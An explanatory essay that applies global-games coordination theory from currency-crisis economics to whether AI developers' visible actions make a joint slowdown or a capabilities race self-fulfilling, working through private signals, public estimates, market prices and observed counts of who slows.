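# Whether the visible actions of rival AI developers make slowing down or racing self-fulfilling

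## Why private information can leave only one outcome

The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete to stay ahead of one another. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for *pacing*, which means letting AI capabilities advance only as fast as safety work. The opposite of pacing is *racing*. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of two competing firms, starts from this obstacle to pacing.

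Such reasoning can make itself true. A developer that expects its rivals to race has a motive to race, and by racing it confirms what they expected of it. Slowing down might work the same way, with each developer slowing because it expects the others to. An outcome is *self-fulfilling* when it happens because people expect it and another outcome was also possible. AI developers can read about one another's chip purchases, new models, hires and public statements. If they can see what their rivals do, could a joint slowdown sustain itself, and could a race sustain itself in the same circumstances?

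Economists have studied self-fulfilling outcomes since at least the 1980s, mostly in currency attacks and bank runs. An influential result from the 1990s suggests that slowing down or racing would not be self-fulfilling. When each player has only a private estimate of the situation, circumstances alone can determine what happens, and expectations have no independent effect. Any case for a self-fulfilling slowdown has to show where the assumptions behind that result fail.

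### A game of slowing or racing

Suppose that many developers, each small relative to the whole, choose once and simultaneously whether to slow or race. A developer that races gets 0. A developer that slows gets 1 − c if the slowdown holds and −c if it collapses, where 1 is the benefit of a slowdown that holds and c, a number between 0 and 1, stands for the revenue and ground lost by slowing. The slowdown holds when the share of developers that slow, A, exceeds the share needed, θ. If θ is 0.4, more than 40% of developers must slow, and a higher θ makes a slowdown harder to achieve.

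In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2006) use the same game to model attacks on a currency peg, with speculators in place of developers and the strength of the peg in place of θ. They point out that setting one payoff to 0 is harmless, because behaviour depends only on the difference between the payoffs of the two options. So the 0 for racing does not imply that a racing developer is indifferent to whether the others manage to slow.

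An *equilibrium* is a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. If all developers slow, A is 1, the slowdown holds, and each earns 1 − c, while a developer that switched to racing would earn 0. If all developers race, A is 0, and one that slowed alone would earn −c instead of 0, because a single small developer cannot lift A above θ. Both patterns are therefore equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1, a situation game theorists call *multiple equilibria*. Outside that range, a developer's best choice does not depend on what others do. It is to slow if θ is below 0, because the slowdown holds even if nobody joins, and to race if θ is 1 or above, because the slowdown fails even if everyone joins.

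The toy game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline because its developers would prefer to slow down if enough others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so a single round has one equilibrium and better information cannot change it. Axios' summary, that no lab can risk slowing down alone, fits either game.

A theory with two equilibria cannot explain why an attack comes when it does, and it cannot be used to predict whether a policy would make one less likely. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, note that the European exchange-rate system was ripe for attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. Concerted selling could have broken either peg at any point in those periods.

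### One threshold from many private estimates

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the *global game*, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. In its example, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing yields r if the other player also invests and r − 1 if not, while staying out yields 0. If r is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Once each player sees r only with a private error, the only strategy left is to invest if your estimate exceeds one half. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players end up choosing the *risk-dominant* action, which is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to invest or stay out.

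With the same change, each developer in the toy game receives a *private signal* x, an estimate of θ that only it sees, equal to the true θ plus a normally distributed error of typical size σ_x. Before receiving it, developers have no view about θ. Suppose each developer slows if its signal is below some cutoff k and races otherwise.

The share that slows is the share whose signals fall below k. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution (the probability that a standard bell-curve draw comes out below a given number), that share is Φ((k − θ)/σ_x). It shrinks as θ grows, so it equals θ at exactly one point, t:

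Φ((k − t)/σ_x) = t

The slowdown holds for any θ below t and fails for any θ above it.

Now take the choice of one developer. Given its signal x, it regards θ as normally distributed around x with spread σ_x, and so puts the chance that the slowdown holds at Φ((t − x)/σ_x). Slowing is worthwhile when this chance exceeds the cost c. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent:

Φ((t − k)/σ_x) = c

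The bell curve is symmetric, so reversing the sign inside Φ turns c into 1 − c. That makes the left side of the earlier equation equal to 1 − c, and therefore

t = 1 − c

The result does not depend on the size of the error. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) go through the same derivation in *Observing Actions in Global Games* and stress that there is only one equilibrium, no matter how precisely the players see θ.

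With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If σ_x is 0.1 and θ is 0.4, about 84% of developers receive signals below the cutoff and slow, far more than the 40% needed, so the slowdown holds. At θ = 0.6, only about 16% slow and it fails. If σ_x falls to 0.01, practically everyone slows at θ = 0.4 and practically no one does at θ = 0.6. If θ were common knowledge, either outcome would be possible at both values. With private signals, c, which is what a developer gives up by slowing, also has a definite effect. A slowdown holds for any θ up to 0.8 when c = 0.2, but only up to 0.2 when c = 0.8, so lowering c widens the range of θ in which a slowdown works.

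The derivation assumed that developers use a cutoff. The following argument, with c at 0.5 and σ_x at 0.1, rules out any other pattern. A developer with a signal below 0 thinks it more likely than not that the slowdown will hold without anyone's help, so it slows whatever the others do. Other developers can work out that this group alone would be enough to make the slowdown hold for any θ up to about 0.12. A developer with a signal below 0.12 should therefore slow as well. Repeating the argument raises the bound to about 0.20, then 0.26, and on towards 0.5. From the other end, developers with signals above 1 race whatever the others do. The same reasoning then leads those above 0.88 to race, then those above 0.80, and so on. The two bounds meet at 0.5, leaving no range of signals in which expectations could change the choice. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, gives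 a short proof of this kind for the two-player investment game.

Developers don't have to reason through endless rounds of elimination to reach this outcome. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, show that a much simpler rule leads to the same choices. A developer at the cutoff has no idea how its signal ranks among all the signals, so every rank is equally likely. It should therefore treat every value of A from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The slowdown holds if A is above t, which has probability 1 − t, and setting this equal to c again yields t = 1 − c. More precise private signals do not reduce the doubt about rank, because they shrink a developer's doubt about θ and the differences between developers' signals in the same proportion. *Common belief foundations of global games* (2016) generalizes the result by showing that a single action survives whenever players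 are close to common certainty of such beliefs about rank.

Private errors destroy common knowledge, and Morris and Shin's currency paper gives a way to count the layers of knowledge about others' knowledge that remain. Suppose that errors never exceed 0.05 and that a developer's signal is 0.4. The developer knows that θ is at least 0.35. Other signals may be as low as 0.30, so it can be sure only that the others know θ to be at least 0.25. The lower bound falls by 0.1 at each further layer, to 0.15, then 0.05, then −0.05. At the fifth layer, the developer can no longer exclude the case in which slowing is best whatever anyone does, even though it knows that θ is at least 0.35. This remote possibility is enough to start the elimination argument.

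The single outcome need not be good. At c = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, every developer would gain 0.5 if all of them slowed, but they race. Levin makes the same point about the investment game, where both players benefit from investing together whenever r is above 0 but do so only when r is above 0.5.

### Adding a public signal from outside

Besides their private estimates, developers have a *public signal*, an estimate that everyone sees and knows that everyone sees. For example, an independent scientific panel might publish its estimate of how many developers a slowdown would need. The published figure is z, and its error has typical size σ_z, which does not depend on what the developers do. Each developer averages z with its own private signal, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

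The two conditions from before, one for the threshold and one for the indifferent developer, then combine into a single equation for t:

Φ⁻¹(t) − (σ_x/σ_z²)(t − z) = √(1 + σ_x²/σ_z²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The right side does not contain t, so the number of equilibria depends on the shape of the left side. Its leading term climbs with a slope that is never less than √(2π), about 2.51, and the public signal subtracts a slope of σ_x/σ_z². If the subtraction is no larger than √(2π), the left side climbs throughout and meets the right side once. If it is larger, the left side can rise, fall and rise again, and there may be three solutions. The condition for a single equilibrium whatever the value of z, which Angeletos and Werning credit to Morris and Shin, is therefore

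σ_x ≤ σ_z²√(2π)

With σ_z = 0.5, the limit on the private error is about 0.63. The limit is proportional to the square of σ_z, so the condition becomes much stricter as public information improves. The limit is 0.10 at σ_z = 0.2 and 0.025 at σ_z = 0.1, where it is a quarter of the public error.

Suppose both errors are 0.2, the cost is 0.5 and the published figure is 0.5. The private error is twice the limit, and the equation has three solutions, with thresholds near 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99. A slowdown at θ = 0.4 or θ = 0.6 may hold or collapse, depending on which threshold developers expect one another to use. There is more than one equilibrium only while the published figure lies between roughly 0.36 and 0.64.

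Sharper private information removes equilibria and sharper public information brings them back, although both reduce uncertainty about θ, because they have opposite effects on how well developers can forecast one another. In the example just given, a developer with a private signal of 0.6 averages it with the published 0.5 and expects other signals to lie around 0.55. If the prevailing threshold is 0.99, developers slow on any signal below about 1.49, so this developer can expect nearly all of them to slow. If the threshold is 0.01, they slow only on signals below about −0.49, so it can expect nearly all of them to race. Either expectation gives developers reason to act in the way that makes it correct. If the private error falls to 0.05, developers put about 94% of the weight on their own signals, which differ from one developer to the next, and the published figure hardly matters. A developer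 near the cutoff again cannot tell whether most of the others are above or below it. As Angeletos and Werning explain, precise private information makes each player rely on its own signal and so makes the others harder to predict.

*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) concluded from uniqueness that multiple equilibria result from two assumptions theorists had made for convenience: that the circumstances are common knowledge, and that players are certain of one another's behaviour. *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (Hellwig, 2000) objected that this conclusion is fragile. If perfect common knowledge is the limit of ever better information, multiple equilibria survive in that limit as long as some of the information is public and valuable. The published version, *Public information, private information,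 and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002), shows that they survive if the variance of the public signal shrinks more than half as fast as that of the private signals. This is equivalent to the inequality above, with σ_z² falling faster than σ_x. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast public information improves relative to private information, which the mathematics cannot settle for any particular industry.

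Public information has an outsized influence even where only one equilibrium exists. Suppose the public error σ_z is 0.5, the private error σ_x is 0.3 and c = 0.5, which is well within the limit for a single equilibrium. A published figure of 0.3 then raises the threshold for a successful slowdown to about 0.67, and a figure of 0.7 lowers it to about 0.33. With a private error of 0.05, the same figures move the threshold only to 0.52 and 0.48. In their survey, Morris and Shin say public information has this outsized influence because people learn from it about others' beliefs as well as about the circumstances. They had already argued that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size.

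RAND, a research organization, concludes in its analysis of the race towards artificial general intelligence that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. In the toy game, common knowledge at c = 0.5 does make a joint slowdown possible at θ = 0.6, where private signals would rule it out, but it also makes a race possible at θ = 0.4, where private signals would guarantee a slowdown.

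### The assumptions behind the single outcome

The result holds only if slowing becomes more attractive as more developers slow. Some features of AI competition may have the opposite effect. For instance, a rival's pause could leave a larger prize for whoever keeps going. In that case the game is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and the threshold 1 − c does not apply.

The result also requires developers to think it possible that θ lies below 0, where slowing is right whatever the others do. This could happen if, for example, a government were about to impose the slowdown anyway and developers that prepared early would have an advantage. If every developer were certain that θ was not below 0, universal racing would remain an equilibrium whatever private signals they received, because the elimination from below would have no starting point. Given the proposals for mandatory limits on AI,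 this possibility is not far-fetched, but it is an empirical matter, and the whole result depends on it.

The players are also many and small, so none of them can change the outcome alone. Morris and Shin's survey finds that the number of players doesn't affect the cutoff in the investment game, and that two players behave much like many. That is partly reassuring, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, each of which might decide by itself whether a slowdown succeeds, and the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has just two.

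Finally, the argument assumes that no player sees another act. Grafenhofer and Kuhle identify this as an implicit assumption of the early global games, and they find it out of place in settings where economists apply them, since depositors can see the queue outside a bank before they decide whether to join it. The public signal in the inequality above has the same limitation, because its error σ_z stays fixed however well informed the developers become. That is reasonable for an outside panel's estimate. But a market price or a visible count of who has already slowed is an *endogenous* public signal, meaning that the players' own behaviour produces it, and it can become more precise as their private information does.

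## Market prices that pool private information

If developers trade an asset on their private estimates of θ, its price combines information that no single developer has, and each can see the price before choosing whether to slow or race. Economists worked out the consequences of such prices for currency attacks, where speculators watch interest rates and option prices before deciding whether to sell the currency.

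### Atkeson's objection

The economist Andrew Atkeson raised the problem in a comment published with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper. His example is a crowd facing riot police. Each person can leave, for a payoff of 0, or riot. Rioters get loot if enough people riot to overwhelm the police, and otherwise the police arrest them. If each person's only information about the strength of the police is a precise private signal, a single threshold of police strength determines who wins, as in the toy game.

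Atkeson then adds an asset whose payout depends on the claims an insurance company will face after the riot, which are large if the crowd wins and small if it loses. People see the asset's price before they choose. If the price correctly reflects the future payout, it takes one value whenever the crowd will win and another whenever it will lose. Anyone who sees the price then knows the outcome and has no reason to act on a private signal. The differences of belief that produced the single threshold disappear, and in Atkeson's words the argument "goes out the window".

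Anyone who defends the single equilibrium by arguing that the price does not reveal the outcome would have to explain why the price fails to pool what people know. Atkeson granted that rioters probably don't consult asset prices, but he found it much less plausible that currency traders ignore them. In the discussion that followed, Morris agreed that prices would gradually reveal information in a model with many periods, and suggested studying one in which private information also keeps arriving.

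### A price with random supply

In Angeletos and Werning's model, the price stays imperfect because the supply of the asset is random and nobody observes it, an assumption they took from earlier work on financial markets by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. A high price may mean that traders' estimates are high or that the asset is scarce. The price therefore pools information, in their words, "without restoring common knowledge", and any multiple equilibria must have another cause.

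In the toy game, the model has two stages. Each developer first receives a private signal x of θ, with error σ_x, and trades an asset that pays θ, so a high price suggests that a slowdown would need many participants. Then everyone sees the price p and chooses whether to slow or race, as in the game with a published figure. Trading profits don't affect the payoffs from slowing. The supply of the asset is random and equals σ_ε·ε, where ε is a draw from the standard bell curve. The size of this randomness, σ_ε, acts as *observation noise*, the error in what everyone sees of the players' combined behaviour (here, their combined buying).

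To find how accurate the price is, guess that it equals θ plus a normally distributed error of size σ_p, and check the guess at the end. A developer averages x and p to estimate θ, as it did with the published figure. It buys more of the asset when the expected gain is larger, and less when the risk is larger or when it is more averse to risk, which the number γ measures. Its demand is

k = (E[θ | x, p] − p) / (γ · Var[θ | x, p]) = (x − p) / (γσ_x²)

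The size of the price error no longer appears on the right side. A more accurate price makes the developer surer of its estimate, which favours a bigger position, but it also pulls the estimate towards p and shrinks the expected gain in the same proportion.

Across all developers the private errors cancel, so total demand is (θ − p)/(γσ_x²). Setting this equal to the supply σ_ε·ε yields

p = θ − γσ_εσ_x²·ε

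The guess was correct, and the price error is σ_p = γσ_εσ_x², which is proportional to the square of the private error σ_x. When σ_x halves, developers trade four times as much on any given gap between their signal and the price, so a supply shock of a given size moves the price only a quarter as far.

The price now takes the place of the published figure in the earlier condition for a single equilibrium, σ_x ≤ σ_z²√(2π). Putting σ_p where σ_z stood, and reversing the inequality, gives the condition for several equilibria:

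σ_ε²σ_x³ < 1/(γ²√(2π))

With γ = 1 the right side is about 0.40. Let σ_ε be 2. When the private error σ_x is 0.5, the left side is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, so there is one equilibrium. When σ_x is 0.25, the left side is about 0.06, so there are several. The switch happens at a σ_x of about 0.46. Better private information brings back multiple equilibria because halving the private error cuts the price error to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. If an outside panel had published an estimate with a fixed error of 0.5, there would have been one equilibrium in both cases.

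At σ_x = 0.25, with c = 0.5 and a price of 0.5, the threshold for a successful slowdown can be practically 0, 0.5 or practically 1, so a joint slowdown and a joint race are both possible at almost any θ between 0 and 1. The same holds for every price between about 0.15 and 0.85. Angeletos and Werning prove that as either σ_x or σ_ε shrinks towards zero, both outcomes become possible for every θ between 0 and 1. When the public signal had a fixed error, ever better private information led to a single threshold, but here it leads back to the case of common knowledge.

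Even while there is only one equilibrium, random changes in the asset's supply, which have nothing to do with θ, affect the outcome more as developers' private information improves. At c = 0.5, the slowdown then holds when θ is below Φ(ε/(γσ_εσ_x)). If the asset happens to be plentiful, with ε = 1, its price falls and θ looks smaller than it is. This raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.69 when the private error is 1, and from 0.50 to 0.84 when it is 0.5, so supply decides the outcome over a wider range of θ in the second case.

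A market price and an outside estimate can together produce several equilibria even when each alone would leave only one. Suppose the private error σ_x, the price error and the error of a panel's estimate are all 0.5. The price and the estimate then amount to a public signal with an error of about 0.35, and a single equilibrium would require a private error of at most 0.31. No value of σ_x restores uniqueness in this example, because less accurate private signals make developers rely more on the panel, and more accurate ones make the price too accurate.

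These results do not depend on financial markets. Angeletos and Werning give the example of a talk show that invites N people at random to announce their private signals to everyone. The public error is then σ_x/√N, and there are several equilibria whenever the private error σ_x is below N/√(2π), which is 0.40 with a single guest. As before, the result depends on the public error falling faster than the square root of the private error. It does so on the talk show and, by a wide margin, in the market, but it need not do so in general.

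### When the asset's payoff depends on the outcome

The value of many assets depends on what the players do. A maker of AI chips, for example, presumably earns more if developers race. Angeletos and Werning study such an asset, which pays −Φ⁻¹(A), where A is the share of developers that slow. The payoff is 0 if half of them slow, positive if fewer do and negative if more do.

A higher price normally reduces demand. Here it also leads developers to expect a race, so fewer of them slow down and the asset pays more. If the second effect is strong enough, demand rises with the price over some range and can equal supply at three prices. With γ = 1, σ_ε = 2, σ_x = 0.05, c = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, and with supply at its average, the market clears at about −12, 0 or 12. Practically every developer races at a price of 12 and slows down at −12.

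Each developer has only one sensible choice once it has seen the price, but the same θ and supply of the asset can produce more than one price. Someone who watched the price jump from −12 to 12 could not infer that a slowdown had become harder, since θ might not have changed.

Precise signals make this asset riskier, because developers then act almost in unison and the payoff swings further. The risk holds back trading, so the price error is γσ_εσ_x, proportional to the private error instead of its square. Several equilibria exist if

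σ_ε²σ_x < 1/(γ²√(2π))

With γ = 1 and σ_ε = 2, the private error must be below about 0.10 for several equilibria to exist. An error of 0.25 gives only one equilibrium here, though it gave several when the asset paid θ.

### What can restore a single equilibrium

Suppose the asset pays θ plus an extra random amount that no trader can predict, as a share price might if it reflected many things besides the prospects for a slowdown. Traders then face a risk that no private signal can remove, so they never trade aggressively enough to make the price very accurate. Angeletos and Werning show that there is again only one equilibrium once private signals are precise enough. If the extra amount has a typical size of 0.2, with γ = 1 and σ_ε = 2 as before, the price error cannot fall below 0.08. There is then one equilibrium at σ_x = 0.5, several at 0.25 and at 0.1, and one again at 0.01. When the payoff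 depends on the outcome, however, several equilibria remain despite the extra noise, because the payoff becomes more sensitive to θ as private signals improve.

The number of equilibria also depends on how people trade. Traders in the model submit demand schedules, which state how much they would buy at every possible price. Real traders often place market orders, which fix the quantity and leave the price open. Challe and Chrétien (2018), in *Market microstructure, information aggregation and equilibrium uniqueness in a global game*, show that the risk of a bad price makes these traders more cautious, so the price reflects less of their information and multiple equilibria become less likely. *Market composition and price informativeness in a large market* finds that if everyone uses market orders, the accuracy of the price has a ceiling however well informed the traders are. If demand schedules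 cost even slightly more than market orders, almost all traders switch to market orders as their signals become very precise. With this ceiling, the fixed-error condition applies again, and sufficiently precise private signals leave one equilibrium.

The model also assumes that the traders are the people who later choose. If outside investors set the price instead, its accuracy depends on what they know. Suppose the investors' private errors are 0.5, which makes the price error 0.5 in the running example. Developers could then reduce their own errors from 0.5 to 0.25 or less without making the price more accurate, and they would stay in the region with one equilibrium. There would be several equilibria only if the investors also became well informed.

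Lasting disagreement between players can also prevent self-fulfilling outcomes. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) lets players start with different beliefs about θ and know that they differ. Without a public signal, there is always exactly one equilibrium if the spread of these starting beliefs exceeds 1/√(2π), about 0.40. This is because a wide spread leaves few players with moderate beliefs, and only moderates switch sides according to what they expect others to do. In the AI case, some developers might be convinced that a slowdown can't work and others that it easily could, and neither group would pay much attention to what it expected rivals to do.

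In the abstract, Kuhle calls this disagreement a "robust anchor" for unique equilibria, and a wide enough spread of starting beliefs restores a single equilibrium even with a market price. But the spread required can be very large. If γ = 1, σ_ε = 2 and σ_x = 0.25, and each developer regards its own starting belief as accurate to within about 0.5, Kuhle's formula gives a required spread of about 6.7, on a scale where the range of interest is 0 to 1. An accurate price outweighs the starting beliefs, and for any fixed spread, several equilibria return once private signals are precise enough.

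### Prices that also change the incentives

In the models so far, the price matters to the second stage only as information. In a currency crisis, a high interest rate also makes it expensive to borrow the currency in order to sell it, and hurts the domestic economy, which gives the central bank a reason to give up the peg. Chip prices might have a similar double role in AI, since heavy buying would push them up, which would suggest that rivals are racing and also make racing more expensive.

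Tarashev (2003), in *Currency crises and the informational role of interest rates*, shows that these extra roles can leave one equilibrium where information alone would produce several. In the model, the central bank devalues if w times the interest-rate gap, plus the outflow of reserves, exceeds a limit that rises with the strength of the economy. The weight w measures how much the bank dislikes high interest rates. As private signals become very precise, there is a single equilibrium in all circumstances only if w is below 2 and the variance of the shocks to the supply of domestic bonds is at least w²/(4 − w²). The required variance is about 0.33 at w = 1 and about 9.3 at w = 1.9.

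The reason is that a higher interest rate puts pressure on the central bank but also attracts money into the domestic currency, which slows the loss of reserves. More precise private signals make speculators surer about the economy, which helps them coordinate. But these signals also make speculators more alike, so a small change in the interest rate moves more money and its net effect on the peg is harder to predict. In Tarashev's model, these two effects of more precise signals cancel, and the number of equilibria depends on w and the supply shocks instead. Speculators can know the state of the economy almost perfectly, and know that others know it, and still be unsure what the others will do.

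Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, combine the same elements but find several equilibria, as long as the supply of domestic bonds responds strongly enough to the interest rate and shocks to that supply are small. This holds whether the bank devalues because interest rates are too high or because it has lost too many reserves. In the published version (2006), they conclude that, except in special cases, noisy private signals do not remove the multiple equilibria, and that the uniqueness results from global games do not apply to currency crises in which a market sets the interest rate.

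Part of the difference between the two models comes from how they treat the supply of bonds. In Tarashev's model, supply does not respond to the interest rate. Investors must together hold the whole supply, so the outflow of reserves depends only on the supply shock. Expectations can then move the interest rate but not the reserves, whereas they can move both if supply responds to the rate. In both models, large supply shocks favour a single equilibrium.

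A government that trades in the market can change the size of those shocks, and so the accuracy of the price. Tarashev (2007), in *Speculative Attacks and the Information Role of the Interest Rate*, argues that official intervention may strengthen a peg in this way. In his earlier paper, he also warns that while making a noisy price more accurate helps speculators see that a sound economy is sound, beyond a certain accuracy it lets them coordinate on an attack for no economic reason, prompted by an irrelevant event that economists call a *sunspot*.

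Applying any of these boundaries requires estimating the size of the errors in private and public information. Hélène Rey, who also commented on Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, thought this extremely difficult, because it is not even clear whether private information means inside knowledge or just differences in temperament among people who read the same news. She suggested looking instead for events that change how much information a market pools, such as the opening of a futures market, and checking whether prices then behave differently.

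## Models in which players see one another act

Developers learn about one another only indirectly from a market price, which reflects what traders believed before anyone slowed or raced. They can also watch one another's behaviour directly. To model this, Angeletos and Werning drop the market and give everyone a noisy signal of the share of players who are acting. They had in mind bank runs and riots, where news of a panic brings out more people and nobody is likely to be "in the dark about what others are doing".

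### A shared reading of how many slow

In the toy game, each developer still has its private signal x of θ, with error σ_x. Everyone now also sees the same reading, y, of the share that slows, A:

y = Φ⁻¹(A) + σ_ε·ε

The function Φ⁻¹ converts the share to a position on the bell curve. A value of 0 means that half of the developers are slowing, 1 means 84%, −1 means 16% and 3 means 99.9%. Angeletos and Werning use this scale because it keeps all the errors normally distributed. As in the market, ε is a chance error and σ_ε is the observation noise. If σ_ε is 1, a typical error turns a true share of 50% into a reading of 16% or 84%, so the count is imprecise.

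To find what y reveals about θ, suppose that developers who see it slow when their private signal is below a cutoff k(y). The share that slows is then Φ((k(y) − θ)/σ_x). Putting this share into the definition of y and rearranging gives

k(y) − σ_x·y = θ − σ_xσ_ε·ε

Everyone sees y and can work out the cutoff, so everyone knows the left side. The right side is θ plus a normally distributed error. Seeing the reading is therefore equivalent to seeing a published estimate of θ whose error is

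σ_y = σ_xσ_ε

When the private error halves, the public error halves too. With sharp private signals, a small difference in θ moves many developers across the cutoff, and the count changes noticeably. Putting this error in place of σ_z in the condition σ_x ≤ σ_z²√(2π), as with the price, shows that several equilibria exist if

σ_ε²σ_x < 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

The condition is the same as for an asset whose payoff depends on the outcome, with γ = 1, because that asset's price also reveals the share that slows. As with prices, both outcomes become possible for every θ between 0 and 1 as σ_x or σ_ε approaches zero. As σ_ε grows without limit, the reading becomes useless and there is again a single threshold, 1 − c.

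Even an inaccurate reading can allow several equilibria. If σ_x is 0.1, several exist for any σ_ε below about 2, and when σ_ε is 2, a typical error turns a true share of 50% into a reading of 2% or 98%. A remark by Grafenhofer and Kuhle about the game without any reading helps explain why such an inaccurate reading is enough. A developer's private signal of θ already gives it a rough estimate of the others' actions, since (k − x)/σ_x equals Φ⁻¹(A) plus an error of size 1, however precisely developers know θ. A public reading with σ_ε = 1 is exactly as accurate as this private estimate, but all developers see the same reading, so each knows what the others are reacting to.

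### Fixed replies to a reading that can settle at two levels

The slowdown holds if θ is below a threshold t(y), which now depends on the reading. Solving the two conditions from the basic game, one for the threshold and one for the indifferent developer, gives

t(y) = Φ( y/(1 + σ_ε²) + σ_ε/√(1 + σ_ε²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c) )

and the cutoff is k(y) = t(y) + σ_xΦ⁻¹(t(y)). For each reading there is one threshold and one cutoff. In the game with a published figure, developers who saw the same figure could still expect one another to use any of three thresholds. Here they have nothing left to guess about. With c = 0.5, σ_x = 0.1 and σ_ε = 1, a developer that sees a reading of 2 slows if its estimate of θ is below 0.94, and one that sees a reading of −2 slows only if its estimate is below 0.06.

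Several equilibria can still exist, because the developers' replies to the reading also determine it. In their 2004 working paper, Angeletos and Werning explain this with the extreme case in which nobody makes errors. Each developer then knows θ and sees A, so its best reply is to slow if A exceeds θ and to race otherwise. For any θ between 0 and 1, this rule is consistent with everyone slowing and with everyone racing.

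The same happens with noise. Take c = 0.5, σ_x = 0.1 and σ_ε = 1, and suppose the reading happens to contain no chance error (ε = 0). Putting the formula for the cutoff into the earlier equation shows that the reading must satisfy

Φ(y/2) − 0.05y = θ

At θ = 0.4 the equation has three solutions, at about 12, −0.69 and −8. At 12 practically every developer slows and the slowdown holds, and at −8 practically every developer races. At −0.69 about 25% of developers slow, but this solution is not stable. Suppose developers revise their choices in rounds, treating each reading as if it had settled. If half of them slow at first, 84% slow in the next round and nearly all in the one after. If 16% slow at first, the share drops to 8% and then to 1%. The tipping point between these two paths is a share of about 25%.

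At θ = 0.6 the solutions are −12, 0.69 and 8, and the tipping point is at about 75%. Without a reading, private signals would make the slowdown hold at θ = 0.4 and fail at θ = 0.6. Visibility therefore makes both outcomes possible where private signals alone would allow only one. It can help bring about a slowdown if θ is above 1 − c, but below that it can only put at risk a slowdown that would have held anyway.

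A slowdown and a race are both possible for any θ between about 0.21 and 0.79. Better observation, at σ_ε = 0.5, widens this range to between about 0.07 and 0.93. The cost of slowing still matters, though less than before. At c = 0.8, a slowdown is possible only up to θ = 0.2 with private signals alone. With a reading at σ_ε = 1, a slowdown is possible up to about θ = 0.67 and a race from about θ = 0.10.

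If the observation noise is 2.5, σ_ε²σ_x is 0.625, which is above the limit of 0.40, so the equation, now Φ(y/7.25) − 0.086y = θ, has one solution for each θ. At θ = 0.4 the reading is about 3 and 99.9% of developers slow down. At θ = 0.6 it is about −3 and 99.9% race. These figures again assume that the chance error is zero. With a nonzero error, the slowdown holds if θ is below Φ(ε/σ_ε), so an unlucky reading can end a slowdown that private signals would have guaranteed. At θ = 0.4, this happens about 26% of the time if σ_ε is 2.5, but less than 1% of the time if σ_ε is 10, because developers give very little weight to such a poor reading. Better private signals do not reduce this risk, because the formula does not contain σ_x.

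### Early and late movers

Angeletos and Werning concede that the model, taken literally, "clashes with standard game theory", because nobody can react to a choice that others are making at the same moment. They offer it as a compact way to represent people who act on some information about what others are doing, or who can revise their choices when they get it. Their 2004 working paper supports this interpretation with a version in which players move in sequence and the usual rules of game theory apply.

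A share μ of the players moves early, with only private signals. The rest then see a noisy public reading of how many early players acted, and choose using it and their own signals. In the toy game, the slowdown holds if the early and late developers who slow together exceed the share needed. Early developers face a harder choice because they must forecast both θ and the reading that late developers will see. They see no one else's actions, so the share of them that slows depends only on θ, and the reading is again in effect a public estimate of θ with an error of σ_xσ_ε.

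There is exactly one equilibrium if

σ_ε²σ_x ≥ (1 − μ)/√(2π)

and there are several if

σ_ε²σ_x < (1 − μ − μσ_ε²)/√(2π)

With σ_x = 0.1 and σ_ε = 1, several equilibria exist if fewer than about 37% of developers move early, and only one exists if more than about 75% do. Between those shares, neither condition applies. If σ_ε is 0.5, these thresholds rise to 75% and 94%. As μ, the share who move early, approaches zero, the results approach those of the simultaneous game. As it approaches one, almost nobody is left to react to the reading. The result about visible actions therefore holds without the shortcut of letting developers respond to simultaneous moves, provided that enough of them wait to see what others do.

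In this version, the accuracy of the reading does not depend on how many players move early, because even a tiny early group contains so many players that their private errors cancel out. That would not be true of an industry with a handful of leading developers. If only one of them moved early, the others would learn just whether its estimate was above or below its cutoff.

### Private sightings of what others do

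In the models so far, everyone sees the same reading, but developers may each have their own impression, gathered from different contacts and rumours. Grafenhofer and Kuhle study this case with a model of depositors who gather outside a bank before it opens. Each sees the queue imperfectly and can join or leave it until the bank opens, when the choices become final. In equilibrium, nobody wants to join or leave the queue, given what they see. Grafenhofer and Kuhle also apply the model to nonbinding test votes in parliaments and to letters of intent that investors sign before a contract.

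In Grafenhofer and Kuhle's simplest model, each player has a single private signal of A − θ, the margin by which the attack succeeds or fails, with an error of typical size σ_s that differs from player to player. In the toy game, suppose developers slow if the margin they see is above some cutoff. If one more percentage point of developers slows, the margin each developer sees rises by one point, which moves up to 1/(σ_s√(2π)) further percentage points of developers across the cutoff. If σ_s is below 1/√(2π), about 0.40, this figure is greater than 1, so a change in the share that slows can cause a larger further change. The condition on σ_s is equivalent to a precision, 1/σ_s², above 2π, and Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that players can then coordinate on more than one equilibrium.

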